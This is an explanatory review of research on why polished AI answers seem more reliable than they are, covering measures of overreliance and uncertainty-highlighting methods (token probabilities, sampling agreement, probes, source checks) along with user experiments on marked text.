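# Interface designs that stop polished AI answers from seeming more reliable than they are

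## What do these designs try to fix, and how is success measured?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, write by repeatedly predicting which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. They have become very good at producing text that reads well, but some of it is false. Researchers call a model's plausible statement a hallucination if it is false or has no support in its source. Hallucinations may be growing rarer, but those that remain are as well organized and sound as confident as correct answers. In Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, Dan Klein, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, calls such systems "plausibility engines" rather than "truth engines".

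Polish is the surface quality of a text, including its grammar, formatting, structure and confident tone. Researchers and designers have tried several ways to stop readers from mistaking polish for accuracy. An interface can highlight the passages most likely to be wrong, or present the answer in plainer prose or harder-to-read type. It can also add a warning or draft label, or make users do some thinking of their own before they accept an answer. These designs usually take up users' time and lower their confidence in some correct answers. They are hard to judge largely because a design can make people more suspicious without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

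### Why smooth text feels true

Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, define processing fluency as the subjective ease with which a person processes something, such as a sentence. Polish is a property of the text that tends to produce this feeling in the reader, but the feeling can also come from things that have little to do with good writing, such as having seen the sentence before.

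Repeating a statement tends to make people rate it as truer, which psychologists call the truth effect. In the classic demonstration, *Frequency and the conference of referential validity* (1977), Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino had people rate how certain they were that each of 60 statements was true or false, on three occasions two weeks apart. The statements, on subjects such as politics, sports and the arts, were plausible but not things most college students would know. Ratings rose for the statements repeated at every session, whether true or false, and stayed the same for those that were not repeated. Reber and Unkelbach report in their review that the effect also appears when people do not recognise the statement, so it does not depend on their remembering it and trusting the memory.

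Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz varied how easy statements were to read, without repeating them. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999), 229 undergraduates judged 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white computer screen. Some statements were in blue or red, which stood out sharply, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which stood out less. The students judged the easier-to-read statements true more often. In an experiment that Reber and Unkelbach describe, people also found rhyming aphorisms such as "Birds of a feather flock together" truer than versions that ended in a word like "conjointly".

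People are not necessarily foolish to use the cue. In *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015) explain why repetition might go with truth. People mostly tell others what they believe, and a fact has one true version but any number of false ones, so people should hear the true version more often than any particular falsehood. Reber and Unkelbach reach a similar conclusion using Bayes' theorem, arguing that ease of processing is a reliable sign of truth so long as most of the statements a person meets are true.

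The same theorem makes plain what goes wrong when a language model does the writing. The odds that a smooth answer is right are

odds(right, given smooth) = odds(right) × P(smooth, given right) / P(smooth, given wrong).

For human authors, the last fraction was plausibly above one, because people who know a subject tend to write about it more clearly than people who are guessing. For a model that writes right and wrong answers equally smoothly, the fraction is one. If 80 of its 100 answers are right, the odds that an answer is right are four to one, and smooth prose doesn't change them. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues in economic terms that articulate writing was an imperfect but useful signal of competence because it required education and editorial labour, and that generative AI has made it almost free to produce.

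Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 81 people, none with self-reported expertise in the subjects, rated short academic summaries from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some summaries were invented and included a fictional "Hua Dynasty" in ancient China. Without on-screen help, the fabrications averaged 6.28 and the true summaries 5.78, a difference that was not statistically significant. One participant said the texts sounded "believable and well written". This is decent evidence that lay readers cannot pick out a well-made fabrication, but weaker evidence that polish was to blame, since nobody saw a clumsy version of the same text. The topics also differed, since the true summary shown without on-screen help was always about quantum computing, while the false ones were about silk or matcha.

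A similar doubt applies to *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), in which evaluators recognised chatbots' errors less well as the answers became more plausible and more fluent. Errors close to the truth are hard to spot in any style, so fluency may not explain the result. A cleaner test would keep the error the same and vary only the eloquence. Essaied, Mellouli and Khoury (2026) announced such an experiment on experts in *Eclipsing Expertise*, but have not yet reported results.

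The look of a text usually has only a modest effect on how true it seems. Silva and colleagues compare studies by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. Reber and Schwarz's colour experiment has a d of 0.13, against an average of 0.49 for repetition in a meta-analysis of 70 studies, although a few experiments with colour contrast found far larger effects. *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye* (Vogel, Silva and colleagues, 2020) varied both contrast and repetition. On a six-point scale of truth, statements in high contrast averaged 4.36 and statements in low contrast 4.26. Statements whose content people had already met, in other words and another font, averaged 4.52, against 4.09 for new ones. Contrast had a much larger effect on how pretty people found the statements, where it raised ratings by a full point.

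Designers probably can't change belief much by altering only an answer's appearance. But a model's polish also comes from answers that are coherent and easy to follow, and coherence is a common source of processing fluency. No one has measured the size of this kind of polish's effect with anything near the precision of the trivia experiments.

The link between ease and truth can also weaken with experience. In a 2007 experiment, Unkelbach gave people a training round in which colour made statements easy or hard to read, and every easy statement was false and every hard one true. Afterwards they judged easy statements less true than hard ones, even when the ease came from repetition instead of colour. Silva and colleagues found a limit to this learning. After training with colour, people who saw statements that varied in both colour and repetition reversed their use of colour but still treated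 repetition as a sign of truth. Chatbot users may not learn to discount polish in the same way, because they see it in both true and false answers.

### What users do with finished-looking work

Rating trivia differs from office work, but Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, has published evidence from actual use in its AI Fluency Index. "Fluency" there means a person's skill in working with AI, not processing fluency. Anthropic took 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026, all with several exchanges, and had a language model mark which of 11 skilled behaviours appeared in each. In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced an artifact, such as code, a document or an interactive tool.

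Users who were getting artifacts gave the model more direction but scrutinised its output less. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. They were also 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to ask the model to explain its reasoning.

Anthropic suggests that finished-looking work may make people less critical, but it also offers other explanations that fit the figures equally well. Artifact conversations may involve tasks where facts matter less than looks or function, such as laying out an app's screen. Users may also check the work elsewhere, by running the code or sending the draft to a colleague. Those checks are more thorough than typing "are you sure?", but they wouldn't appear in the chat. The comparison is correlational. Nobody randomly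 assigned people to receive artifacts, so a common cause, such as the difficulty of the task, could explain both the artifact and the missing scrutiny. Claude's ordinary replies are also polished, so the Index compares kinds of output, and the kinds of work that call for them, more than it compares polished text with plain text.

*A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) reports a related pattern in a different source, about 27,000 conversations that users of a free ChatGPT service had agreed to make public. Language models rated each user's skill and checked the conversations for failures. Among the least skilled users, 24% of conversations contained a failure, and about 86% of those failures were invisible, meaning that the conversation seemed to end well although the answer did not meet the user's need. Among the most skilled, 64% of conversations contained a failure, but only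 22% of the failures were invisible. Skilled users brought harder tasks, which accounts for some of their failures, and they challenged the answers, which made the failures visible.

The result is suggestive but partly circular. Passive acceptance of answers was the strongest single mark of low skill in the ratings, so users with low ratings would be expected to accept answers passively. The models in the sample, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4.1-mini, are also well behind those of late 2026.

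### Trust, checking and reliance

To test whether a design helps, an experimenter has to know whether each answer was right and whether the person accepted it. Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, which requires people to tell them apart. Someone who accepts every answer from an excellent system will rarely go wrong, but is not judging which answers are right.

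Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that researchers still disagree about how to measure success. They distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. People may rely on a system they distrust because they have no choice. Sixteen of the 22 studies reported the accuracy of final decisions, but this does not show whether people followed the AI because they saw that it was right or because it happened to agree with them.

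Ten of the studies therefore looked at what happens when the person and the AI disagree. Relative AI reliance is how often people who start out wrong switch to the AI's right answer. Relative self-reliance is how often people who start out right keep their answer when the AI is wrong. Both measures require the person to answer before seeing the AI's answer, and 20 of the 22 studies collected that first answer. Chatbot users seldom work that way, because they ask when they don't yet have an answer. Researchers can then record only whether users accept the AI's answer.

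The choice of measure affects what the numbers mean. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI systems answering questions together, people missed 3.9% of the opportunities to gain from correct AI advice (underreliance), and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had begun with the right answer. The rates have different denominators, and both depend on circumstance. When one of the AI systems confirmed a team's wrong answer, underreliance rose to 64.5%, because the definition counts a team as underrelying even if it kept its wrong answer after an AI system agreed with it.

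Reliance is also only the last step, after scepticism and verification. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or may need checking. Verification is checking it against another source, whether or not the check finds the error. In their 2026 review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin observe that most experiments record reliance and leave the earlier steps to be inferred. Each step can fail separately. One user may doubt an answer but accept it because a deadline is near, another may check it on a website that repeats the mistake, and a third may reject a correct answer on a hunch. A design that increases checking has therefore made some progress, but more checking does not by itself mean better decisions.

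Self-reports of checking also call for some caution. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 students. Those who had encountered fabricated case citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never encountered one. A bad experience may teach students to check, but it is just as possible that the students who check are the ones who find the fabrications.

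### A worked example: suspicion and discernment

In this invented example, a system gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a good decision means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. With no help, users accept 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. They accept 72 right answers and reject 8 wrong ones, which makes 80 good decisions. With a general warning on every answer, users accept 78% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. With help that identifies an answer's specific weaknesses instead, they accept 88% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones.

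| Invented example | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Good decisions (of 100) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 72 | 12 | 80 | 1.03 |
| General warning | 62.4 | 8 | 74.4 | 1.03 |
| Targeted help | 70.4 | 6 | 84.4 | 1.70 |

The warning cuts overreliance by a third, from 12 wrong answers accepted to 8. But users also reject 17.6 right answers, up from 8, so they make fewer good decisions than they did without the warning. An experimenter who reported only the drop in overreliance would still call the warning a success.

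Signal detection theory can describe the difference. Psychologists developed it for tasks such as deciding whether a faint tone was present, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who must spot an AI system's faulty outputs. In this model, each answer strikes the user as more or less believable, and the user accepts any answer above a personal cutoff. The believability of right answers and of wrong answers forms two overlapping bell curves, with right answers a little more believable on average. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), which studies people working with decision aids, defines d′ (pronounced "d-prime", and distinct from Cohen's d) as the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means that the user accepts right and wrong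 answers at the same rate, and a larger d′ means that the user tells them apart better.

The calculation needs only the two acceptance rates:

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted),

where z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. With no help, d′ is 1.282 − 0.253, or about 1.03. With the warning it is 0.772 + 0.253, which again comes to about 1.03. The warning has moved the cutoff and left discernment where it was: users have become harder to please, about everything. With targeted help the sum is 1.175 + 0.524, or about 1.70, and here the curves themselves have moved apart.

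Some mistakes do more harm than others. The warning prevents 4 wrong acceptances but causes 9.6 extra wrong rejections, so it is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more than 2.4 times the harm of rejecting a right one. That is surely true for a drug dose or a court filing, but probably not for a dinner recipe. A general warning can therefore be a sensible way to make people more cautious, but it doesn't improve their judgment.

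In real decisions, people can also be too cautious. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, about subjects such as skin lesions, deepfake videos and news headlines. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with a person and was right, the person adopted its answer in only 34% of cases, and when it disagreed and was wrong, the person kept the correct answer in 80%. Those rates correspond to a d′ of roughly 0.4, which means people were poor at telling right advice from wrong, and to a strict cutoff for accepting advice.

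In one of the datasets, people had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. They were right 51% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 87% of the time, so they would have done better by taking more of its advice. A design that made them warier of the AI would have made them less accurate. However, the tasks in these datasets were mostly yes-or-no judgments on which people had their own view. A reader who has no view and is given a page of confident prose may well rely on the AI too much.

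### How often the answers are wrong

The example so far assumes that one answer in five is wrong. Experimenters often make about half of them wrong, because each participant sees only a handful of answers and some must contain errors to test whether people catch them. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, four of the nine combinations of group and topic used a fabricated text. People who use current systems for ordinary questions usually meet far fewer mistakes. Even on 60 legal cases, the chatbots in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* made confident errors at rates of 6.7% for ChatGPT, 15.0% for Perplexity and 31.7% for Meta AI. Those rates leave out hesitant errors, which are not the kind that polish conceals.

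The same invented users, with the same acceptance rates, do very differently as errors become rarer:

| Good decisions per 100 answers | 50 wrong | 20 wrong | 5 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 50 | 80 | 95 |
| No help | 65 | 80 | 87.5 |
| General warning | 69 | 74.4 | 77.1 |
| Targeted help | 79 | 84.4 | 87.1 |

When half the answers are wrong, the warning leads to four more correct decisions per hundred. It helps only when more than 37.5% of answers are wrong, so it does harm when a fifth are. A warning that helps in a sound laboratory study can therefore do harm in a product that makes fewer errors. The targeted help does better, but when five answers in a hundred are wrong, it does slightly worse than no help, because the extra right answers that users reject outnumber the extra wrong ones they catch. At that error rate, accepting every answer works much better than any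 of these, as long as the five errors are no worse than any others.

The table keeps acceptance rates fixed, but real people's rates would change with how often the answers are wrong. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled images missed a larger share of their targets as the targets became rarer, and in one study they missed over half when only 10% of the images contained one. Users who seldom see a wrong answer are therefore likely to accept a larger share of the wrong answers than study participants who see one half the time. Yet they may adjust less than the odds would justify. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) reviews a long line of research on this shortfall, which specialists call "sluggish beta": people move their cutoff too little when the frequency of what they are looking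 for changes.

Catch rates from experiments with many errors therefore probably overstate how often people catch errors in everyday use, and we can't tell by how much from the experiments alone. If experimenters report acceptance rates separately for right and wrong answers, others can at least work out d′ and redo the calculation for their own system's error rate, neither of which is possible from a single accuracy score.

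## How does a system decide which words to mark as doubtful?

The targeted help in the worked example improved judgment because it pointed to an answer's specific weaknesses. A real interface has to find those weaknesses without knowing the right answer. A detector scores each word, line or claim for how doubtful it is, and the interface marks everything above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also marks more correct text. Designers usually show the result as shading. In a design study by Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues (*Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?*), 153 professional developers tended to prefer colours to numbers.

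Detectors differ mainly in where they get the score they use to mark doubtful words. Most get it from the model that wrote the text. This takes little computation, but the score measures how likely the model is to produce the same output again, which is only loosely related to whether the output is true.

### Generation probability and edit models

A language model gives a probability to every token it could write next, so the generation probability of the token it did write comes free. Readers look at words, however, and models often split a word into several tokens. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, average the logarithms of the pieces' probabilities and convert the average back:

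uncertainty of a word = 1 − exp(mean of ln p over its pieces).

Suppose a model writes a word in three pieces with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. The logarithms are −0.105, −0.693 and −0.223, and their mean is −0.341. The word's uncertainty is 1 − exp(−0.341), or about 0.29. An interface with a threshold of 0.3 would leave the word unmarked, although the model gave the middle piece a probability of only 0.5.

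*Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, 2025) instead scores a line of code by its least probable token. By that rule, the word above would have an uncertainty of 0.5. The choice of rule matters for names and dates, where the error may be in a single token. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "born in 2002", in which only the final "02" may be wrong.

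Neither rule solves the main problem with generation probability, which is that it measures how predictable the wording was. Suppose a model is about to write that a war began in 1914, and divides its probability between "began" (0.4), "started" (0.35) and "erupted" (0.25). Any of these words will look doubtful, though all three state the same fact. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) notes that paraphrases of a correct answer raise token-level uncertainty without making the answer less reliable. Meanwhile, a model that has learned a wrong date may write it with a probability of 0.97, and the interface will leave it unmarked.

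Code has the same problem, because a new function can have dozens of good names, so each is improbable. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* where highlighting based on generation probability marked the function's name, but the bug was a 1 that should have been −1. They proposed scoring each token by the chance that a programmer will need to change it. To estimate this, they gave imperfect code completions to nine programmers, six per task, and recorded which tokens each person edited. If four of the six changed a token, its score was 0.67. In their later experiment, highlights from this edit model helped programmers and highlights from generation probability did not.

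The edit model was a record of corrections to the same code that later participants saw, an advantage no product would have. A general version would have to predict edits to new code, perhaps from the logs that coding tools already collect. It would also learn programmers' tastes, because they often rewrite working code.

### Agreement between samples

Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times. Semantic entropy, a widely used version, groups the sampled answers by meaning and computes −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group. If ten answers all name the same city, the result is 0. If five name one city, three another and two a third, it is about 1.03. Answers that differ only in using "began" or "started" fall into the same group, which removes the synonym problem. The method takes ten or more times the computing and gives only a single score for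 the whole answer.

To mark a passage as doubtful, the system must also compare the samples with the original answer. For code, Gros and Devanbu generate five more versions and compare each with the first. A token that matches in three of the five gets a confidence of 0.6. For prose, *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to split an answer into single claims and judge whether each of 20 new answers supports, contradicts or does not address each claim. A claim's uncertainty is the share of contradictions among the answers that support or contradict it. If twelve answers support a claim, four contradict it and four do not address it, its uncertainty is 4/16, or 0.25.

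### Confidence that the model states

A system can also ask the model how confident it is. Gros and Devanbu prompted models for a number between 0 and 1 for every line they had written. GPT-4o's numbers ranked the lines fairly well, but without adjustment they were worse than giving every line the average error rate. They became useful only after the researchers rescaled them with a set of labelled examples.

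A variant called P(True) asks the model whether its answer is correct and uses the probability of the reply "True". Zhang and colleagues found it nearly useless for claims in prose, because the model they tested chose "True" for 93.8% of claims. But when Lalwani, Rakasi and colleagues tried five methods on code from three small models in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, a version of P(True) that uses several samples did best.

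Many chatbots already express doubt in words. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether such phrases have a stable meaning in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each phrase, they measured how consistently a model's repeated samples agreed with the sentences containing it. The level of agreement for a phrase changed from one kind of question to another, and different phrases had nearly the same level. Most models kept the phrases in roughly the same order across tasks, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences. Readers can therefore learn something from the presence of a hedge, but little from whether it is "perhaps" or "probably".

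### Comparison with sources

A system can check an answer against outside documents by splitting it into claims, finding relevant text and judging whether the text supports each claim. This can catch an error that the model would repeat every time it was asked. The check fails when the search finds nothing useful or finds a page with the same mistake. It is also slow, since one sentence may contain many claims and each may need several searches.

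Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web to label names, dates, citations and similar items as supported or not. To measure its accuracy, they tested it on Wikipedia passages in which they had planted 904 errors. It found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items.

*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) tested detectors that compare text with supplied or retrieved sources, using 6,461 examples in which people had marked the unsupported words. Its main measure, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of words the detector marks that are unsupported) with recall (the share of unsupported words that the detector marks). The best detector scored 0.518 overall. It had been trained on RAGTruth, a dataset that supplies about 41% of the benchmark. It scored 0.865 on answers to questions about a supplied text, where all the examples came from RAGTruth,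 and 0.367 on answers to open questions. GPT-5-mini, given only instructions, scored 0.498 overall, and its scores varied less across tasks.

An F1 of about 0.5 is better than it sounds, because people and detectors often agree that something is wrong but disagree about where the error starts and stops. GPT-5-mini's marks overlapped with 74.9% of the spans that people had marked. Another model sorted the spans GPT-5-mini had missed entirely and attributed 64% of them to mistakes by the human labellers, although nobody checked that sorting by hand. Most of the other misses were overgeneralised claims and small unsupported details. GPT-5-mini's F1 on whole sentences was 0.691, which may better reflect how useful its marks are to a reader. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of such benchmarks, also finds that the choice of span boundaries can substantially change reported results.

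### Probes

As a model writes, each layer of its network represents each token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small program trained to estimate from those numbers whether the text is wrong. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. Obeso and colleagues trained probes on the items that Claude had labelled by web search. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, their best probe found 72% of the invented items at a threshold that wrongly marked 10% of the sound ones, compared with 39% for semantic entropy and 30% for token entropy. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The probes target invented details such as names and dates, so they are less suited to catching errors such as crediting a real scientist with a real prize that somebody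 else won.

SpanUQ is a larger probe, with about 25 million adjustable values. It reads three of the model's middle layers, finds where each claim begins and ends, and gives each claim a score. It was trained on the contradiction rates from the 20 samples described above, so it has learned to predict the result of sampling without generating any samples. It adds less than 3% to the model's running time.

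Researchers often score detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong item gets a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Across five models, SpanUQ's AUROC ranged from 0.908 to 0.944, compared with 0.569 to 0.603 for token entropy. However, the test labels came from the same sampling process that SpanUQ had learned from.

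A more convincing test used 2,000 claims that five independent annotators had checked against outside references. The annotators judged 18.6% of the claims wrong. After Zhang and colleagues removed the fifth of claims that SpanUQ scored as most uncertain, 10.5% of the rest were wrong. The removed fifth therefore held about 55% of all the errors, and about half of its claims were wrong. When token entropy was used instead, the removed fifth held about 35% of the errors, and about a third of its claims were wrong. An interface that marked a fifth of the claims would thus mark many more errors with SpanUQ than with token entropy, but would still leave almost half of them unmarked.

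A probe needs access to a model's hidden states, which companies with closed models do not usually provide. Outsiders can instead pass the finished text through an open model and probe that one. Obeso and colleagues found that this typically lowered AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.04.

### A test on code

Code gives a cleaner test than prose because researchers can run it. Gros and Devanbu had GPT-4o write programs for 1,775 problems and ran tests on them. When a program failed, stronger models looked for the smallest change that made it pass, and the researchers counted the changed lines as wrong. They discarded failed programs for which they had no repair, which left 1,368 problems. The table gives results for all of these and for RepoCod, the subset drawn from real GitHub projects. For RepoCod, the researchers trained the probes only on the other datasets, which mimics using them on an unfamiliar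 project. The skill score measures how much better a detector's probabilities are, after rescaling, than always predicting the average error rate. A score of 0 means no better, and 1 is perfect.

| Finding wrong lines in GPT-4o's code | AUROC, all problems | AUROC, RepoCod | Skill score, all problems | Skill score, RepoCod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation probability | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
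| Agreement over five samples | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Stated confidence | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Probe on a small model | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Probe on a larger model | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

Generation probability is the easiest signal to display, but it is the weakest overall and close to useless as a forecast. The probes do best when their training included similar problems, and they lose most of their advantage on the realistic code. Sampling holds up on that code but requires generating everything several more times. GPT-4o is well behind the models of late 2026, and its first attempt passed the tests on only 24% of the RepoCod problems, so these figures come from conditions where errors were common.

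Published scores can also overstate how well detectors work. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports that four of six widely used test sets raise AUROC by up to 0.43 because testers feed the model ready-made answers, whereas real users see answers the model wrote itself. Without this flaw, most established detectors did little better than chance, though two trained probes reached an AUROC of 0.91 on one test set. The tests of SpanUQ and of the probes by Obeso and colleagues avoid this flaw because they used text that the models had generated.

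### Errors that a model repeats

Sampling works because guesses vary. A model that hasn't learned when a minor poet was born will produce a different year each time. But if it has learned a wrong year, it may produce that year every time, with a high generation probability and a high stated confidence, and then none of these signals will give a reason to mark the year as doubtful.

In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), a small Llama model gave the identical output in all ten runs for about 12% of its hallucinations. In the human checks of SpanUQ's labels, claims that fewer than half of the relevant samples contradicted accounted for roughly 147 of the 373 errors, or 39%. Only 8.6% of these claims were wrong, but there were many of them. About 91 of the errors were in claims that fewer than one sample in five contradicted. Even drawing twenty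 samples per question, which takes a lot of compute, would therefore have given little or no warning of about a quarter of the errors.

The training that turns a raw text predictor into a chat assistant may make the problem worse. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five pairs of models, each a raw model and its assistant version, on 22,267 factual questions. Errors that the model gave an average probability of at least 0.95 were 10 to 35 times as common in the assistants as in the raw models. When the researchers sampled ten more answers to each of the questions behind these errors, 68.4% of the errors were stable, meaning the same invented name came back. Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in the raw models but 0.51 in the assistants, which is about chance.

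Even so, these near-certain errors made up only about 5% to 16% of each assistant's errors. The models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable values in a network), and the questions were hard enough that the assistants got more than half wrong. The study shows that the blind spot can grow during training, but not how large it is in the best current models.

Researchers have not settled whether probes can detect what sampling misses. Zhang and colleagues suggest that hidden states may contain signs of doubt that don't appear in the sampled text. Huang and colleagues looked at which word each layer of one model favoured and found no early warning of confident errors, which formed in the same late layers as correct answers. They did not train a probe, however, so a subtler signal could exist. The labels used for training also matter. SpanUQ learned from labels that count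 a repeated error as certain, which trains it to leave such errors unmarked. Probes trained on web-search labels at least have a chance to learn to mark them.

### What a mark is worth

Suppose, in an invented example, that an answer contains 20 claims and 2 are wrong. A detector marks 70% of wrong claims and 10% of right ones, much like the best probes on invented names and dates. On average it marks 1.4 wrong claims and 1.8 right ones. The marks are therefore correct 1.4 times out of 3.2, or about 44% of the time, and 0.6 errors go unmarked. In general,

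precision = r × e / (r × e + f × (1 − e)),

where e is the share of claims that are wrong, r the share of wrong claims the detector marks and f the share of right claims it marks. The same detector looks very different as the model improves:

| Share of claims that are wrong | Marks per 100 claims | Marks that fall on a wrong claim | Wrong claims left unmarked, per 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 88% | 15 |
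| 20% | 22 | 64% | 6 |
| 10% | 16 | 44% | 3 |
| 5% | 13 | 27% | 1.5 |
| 1% | 10.6 | 7% | 0.3 |

When one claim in a hundred is wrong, only about one marked claim in fifteen is an error, and a reader who checks the marks will soon stop checking. Raising the threshold would make the marks more precise but leave more errors unmarked.

Assuming that a detector's quality stays fixed is probably too optimistic. Obeso and colleagues found that their probes did worse on text from larger models than from smaller ones, so detection may become harder as models improve. How often a detector flags text also depends on the error rate in its training data. Huang and Lane tested a detector trained on examples of which 96% contained hallucinations. Its F1 score was 0.556 on a set of questions where errors were frequent, but 0.072 on another where they were rare, because it kept flagging correct text.

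Unmarked text can also mislead. A spell-checker compares every word with a dictionary, so an unmarked word has passed a definite test. Shading based on generation probability involves no such lookup, but readers may assume that the unshaded parts of an AI answer have passed a similar test. In the 20-claim example, 3.6% of unmarked claims are wrong, against 10% of all claims. But if the detector misses errors independently of one another, about half of such answers (1 − 0.7², or 51%) still contain at least one unmarked wrong claim. Huang and Lane and the SpanUQ team both warn that people may trust unmarked errors, though neither group measured this. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, marks on individual words made people agree with the AI more often.

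## Does highlighting doubtful passages help people find errors?

Experiments with marked text have had mixed results, and Villavicencio and colleagues' result is not typical of them. In some, people who saw marks caught far more errors than people who did not. In others, the marks raised or lowered trust without any sign of better decisions. Much of the variation is due to how often the marks fell on real errors and what people could do once they noticed one.

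### Choosing a car

Highlighting worked most clearly in a shopping task. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) had people repeatedly choose the better of two sport utility vehicles for a delivery business. The better vehicle had more cargo space for its length, so every question had a right answer that depended on four measurements.

In the first experiment, 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or a search tool built on a language model, and neither tool highlighted doubtful passages. The language model cut the average time per decision from 3.4 minutes to 1.6. The last question involved the Toyota 4Runner, for which the model often gave the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. On that question, 93% of the people using the search engine chose correctly, against 47% of those using the model. Nobody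 who got a wrong answer from the model went back to check a measurement, and the two groups rated their results about equally reliable.

In the second experiment, 120 people used a language model to answer three questions. One group saw plain text. Another saw red highlighting on any measurement to which the model had given a generation probability of 50% or less. A third saw red on those measurements and green on the others. On the last question, again one that the model tended to get wrong, 26% of the plain-text group chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw red and 58% of those who saw red and green. On the first two questions, where the model was mostly right, all three groups did well. The highlighting therefore helped people reject wrong answers without making them noticeably worse at accepting right ones, so it did more than make them generally suspicious.

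The marks worked by prompting people to ask the model again. On the last question, 31 people with marks began by asking for the whole comparison in a single query, and 15 of them followed up, compared with 5 of 24 on the question before. In the plain-text group, only 2 of the 19 people who began that way on the last question followed up. More than 40% of the people with marks still chose the wrong car.

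Spatharioti and colleagues write that the marks improved accuracy without affecting other outcomes, but their detailed results show some drawbacks. On the last question, people made an average of 2.2 queries with plain text, 3.0 with red marks and 3.6 with both colours, and both groups with marks took longer to decide. The group with both colours was also slower on the two easy questions. Average ratings of the search experience were 4.2 out of 5 with plain text, 3.9 with red marks and 3.7 with both colours. These differences were not statistically significant, but with about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest loss of satisfaction.

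The study's design also favoured the marks in two ways. The researchers chose a last question on which the model usually gave its mistakes a low probability, so the red tended to fall on them. They also gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one on that question, so anyone who asked again was likely to get the right figure, whereas an ordinary chatbot might repeat its mistake.

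### Correcting code

Vasconcelos and colleagues compared two kinds of marks on the same code. Their 30 programmers each did three small Python tasks, with up to ten minutes per task, starting each time from a flawed AI completion. One completion had no marks, one had marks on the tokens with the lowest generation probability, and one had marks from the edit model. Both kinds of marks coloured about 200 characters across the three tasks, but in different places.

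| Average result | No marks | Generation probability | Edit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Workload (0–100, lower is better) | 49.5 | 46.4 | 43.5 |
| Usefulness of marks (1–7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

The programmers changed or deleted about 65% of the tokens that the edit model marked, but only 26% of those marked for low generation probability. They finished sooner with the edit model's marks than with probability marks, and found the edit model's marks more useful. The saving of 40 seconds over unmarked code was only marginally significant, and the differences in tests passed could be chance. The experiment therefore shows that well-placed marks direct a programmer's effort, but not that they make programs more correct.

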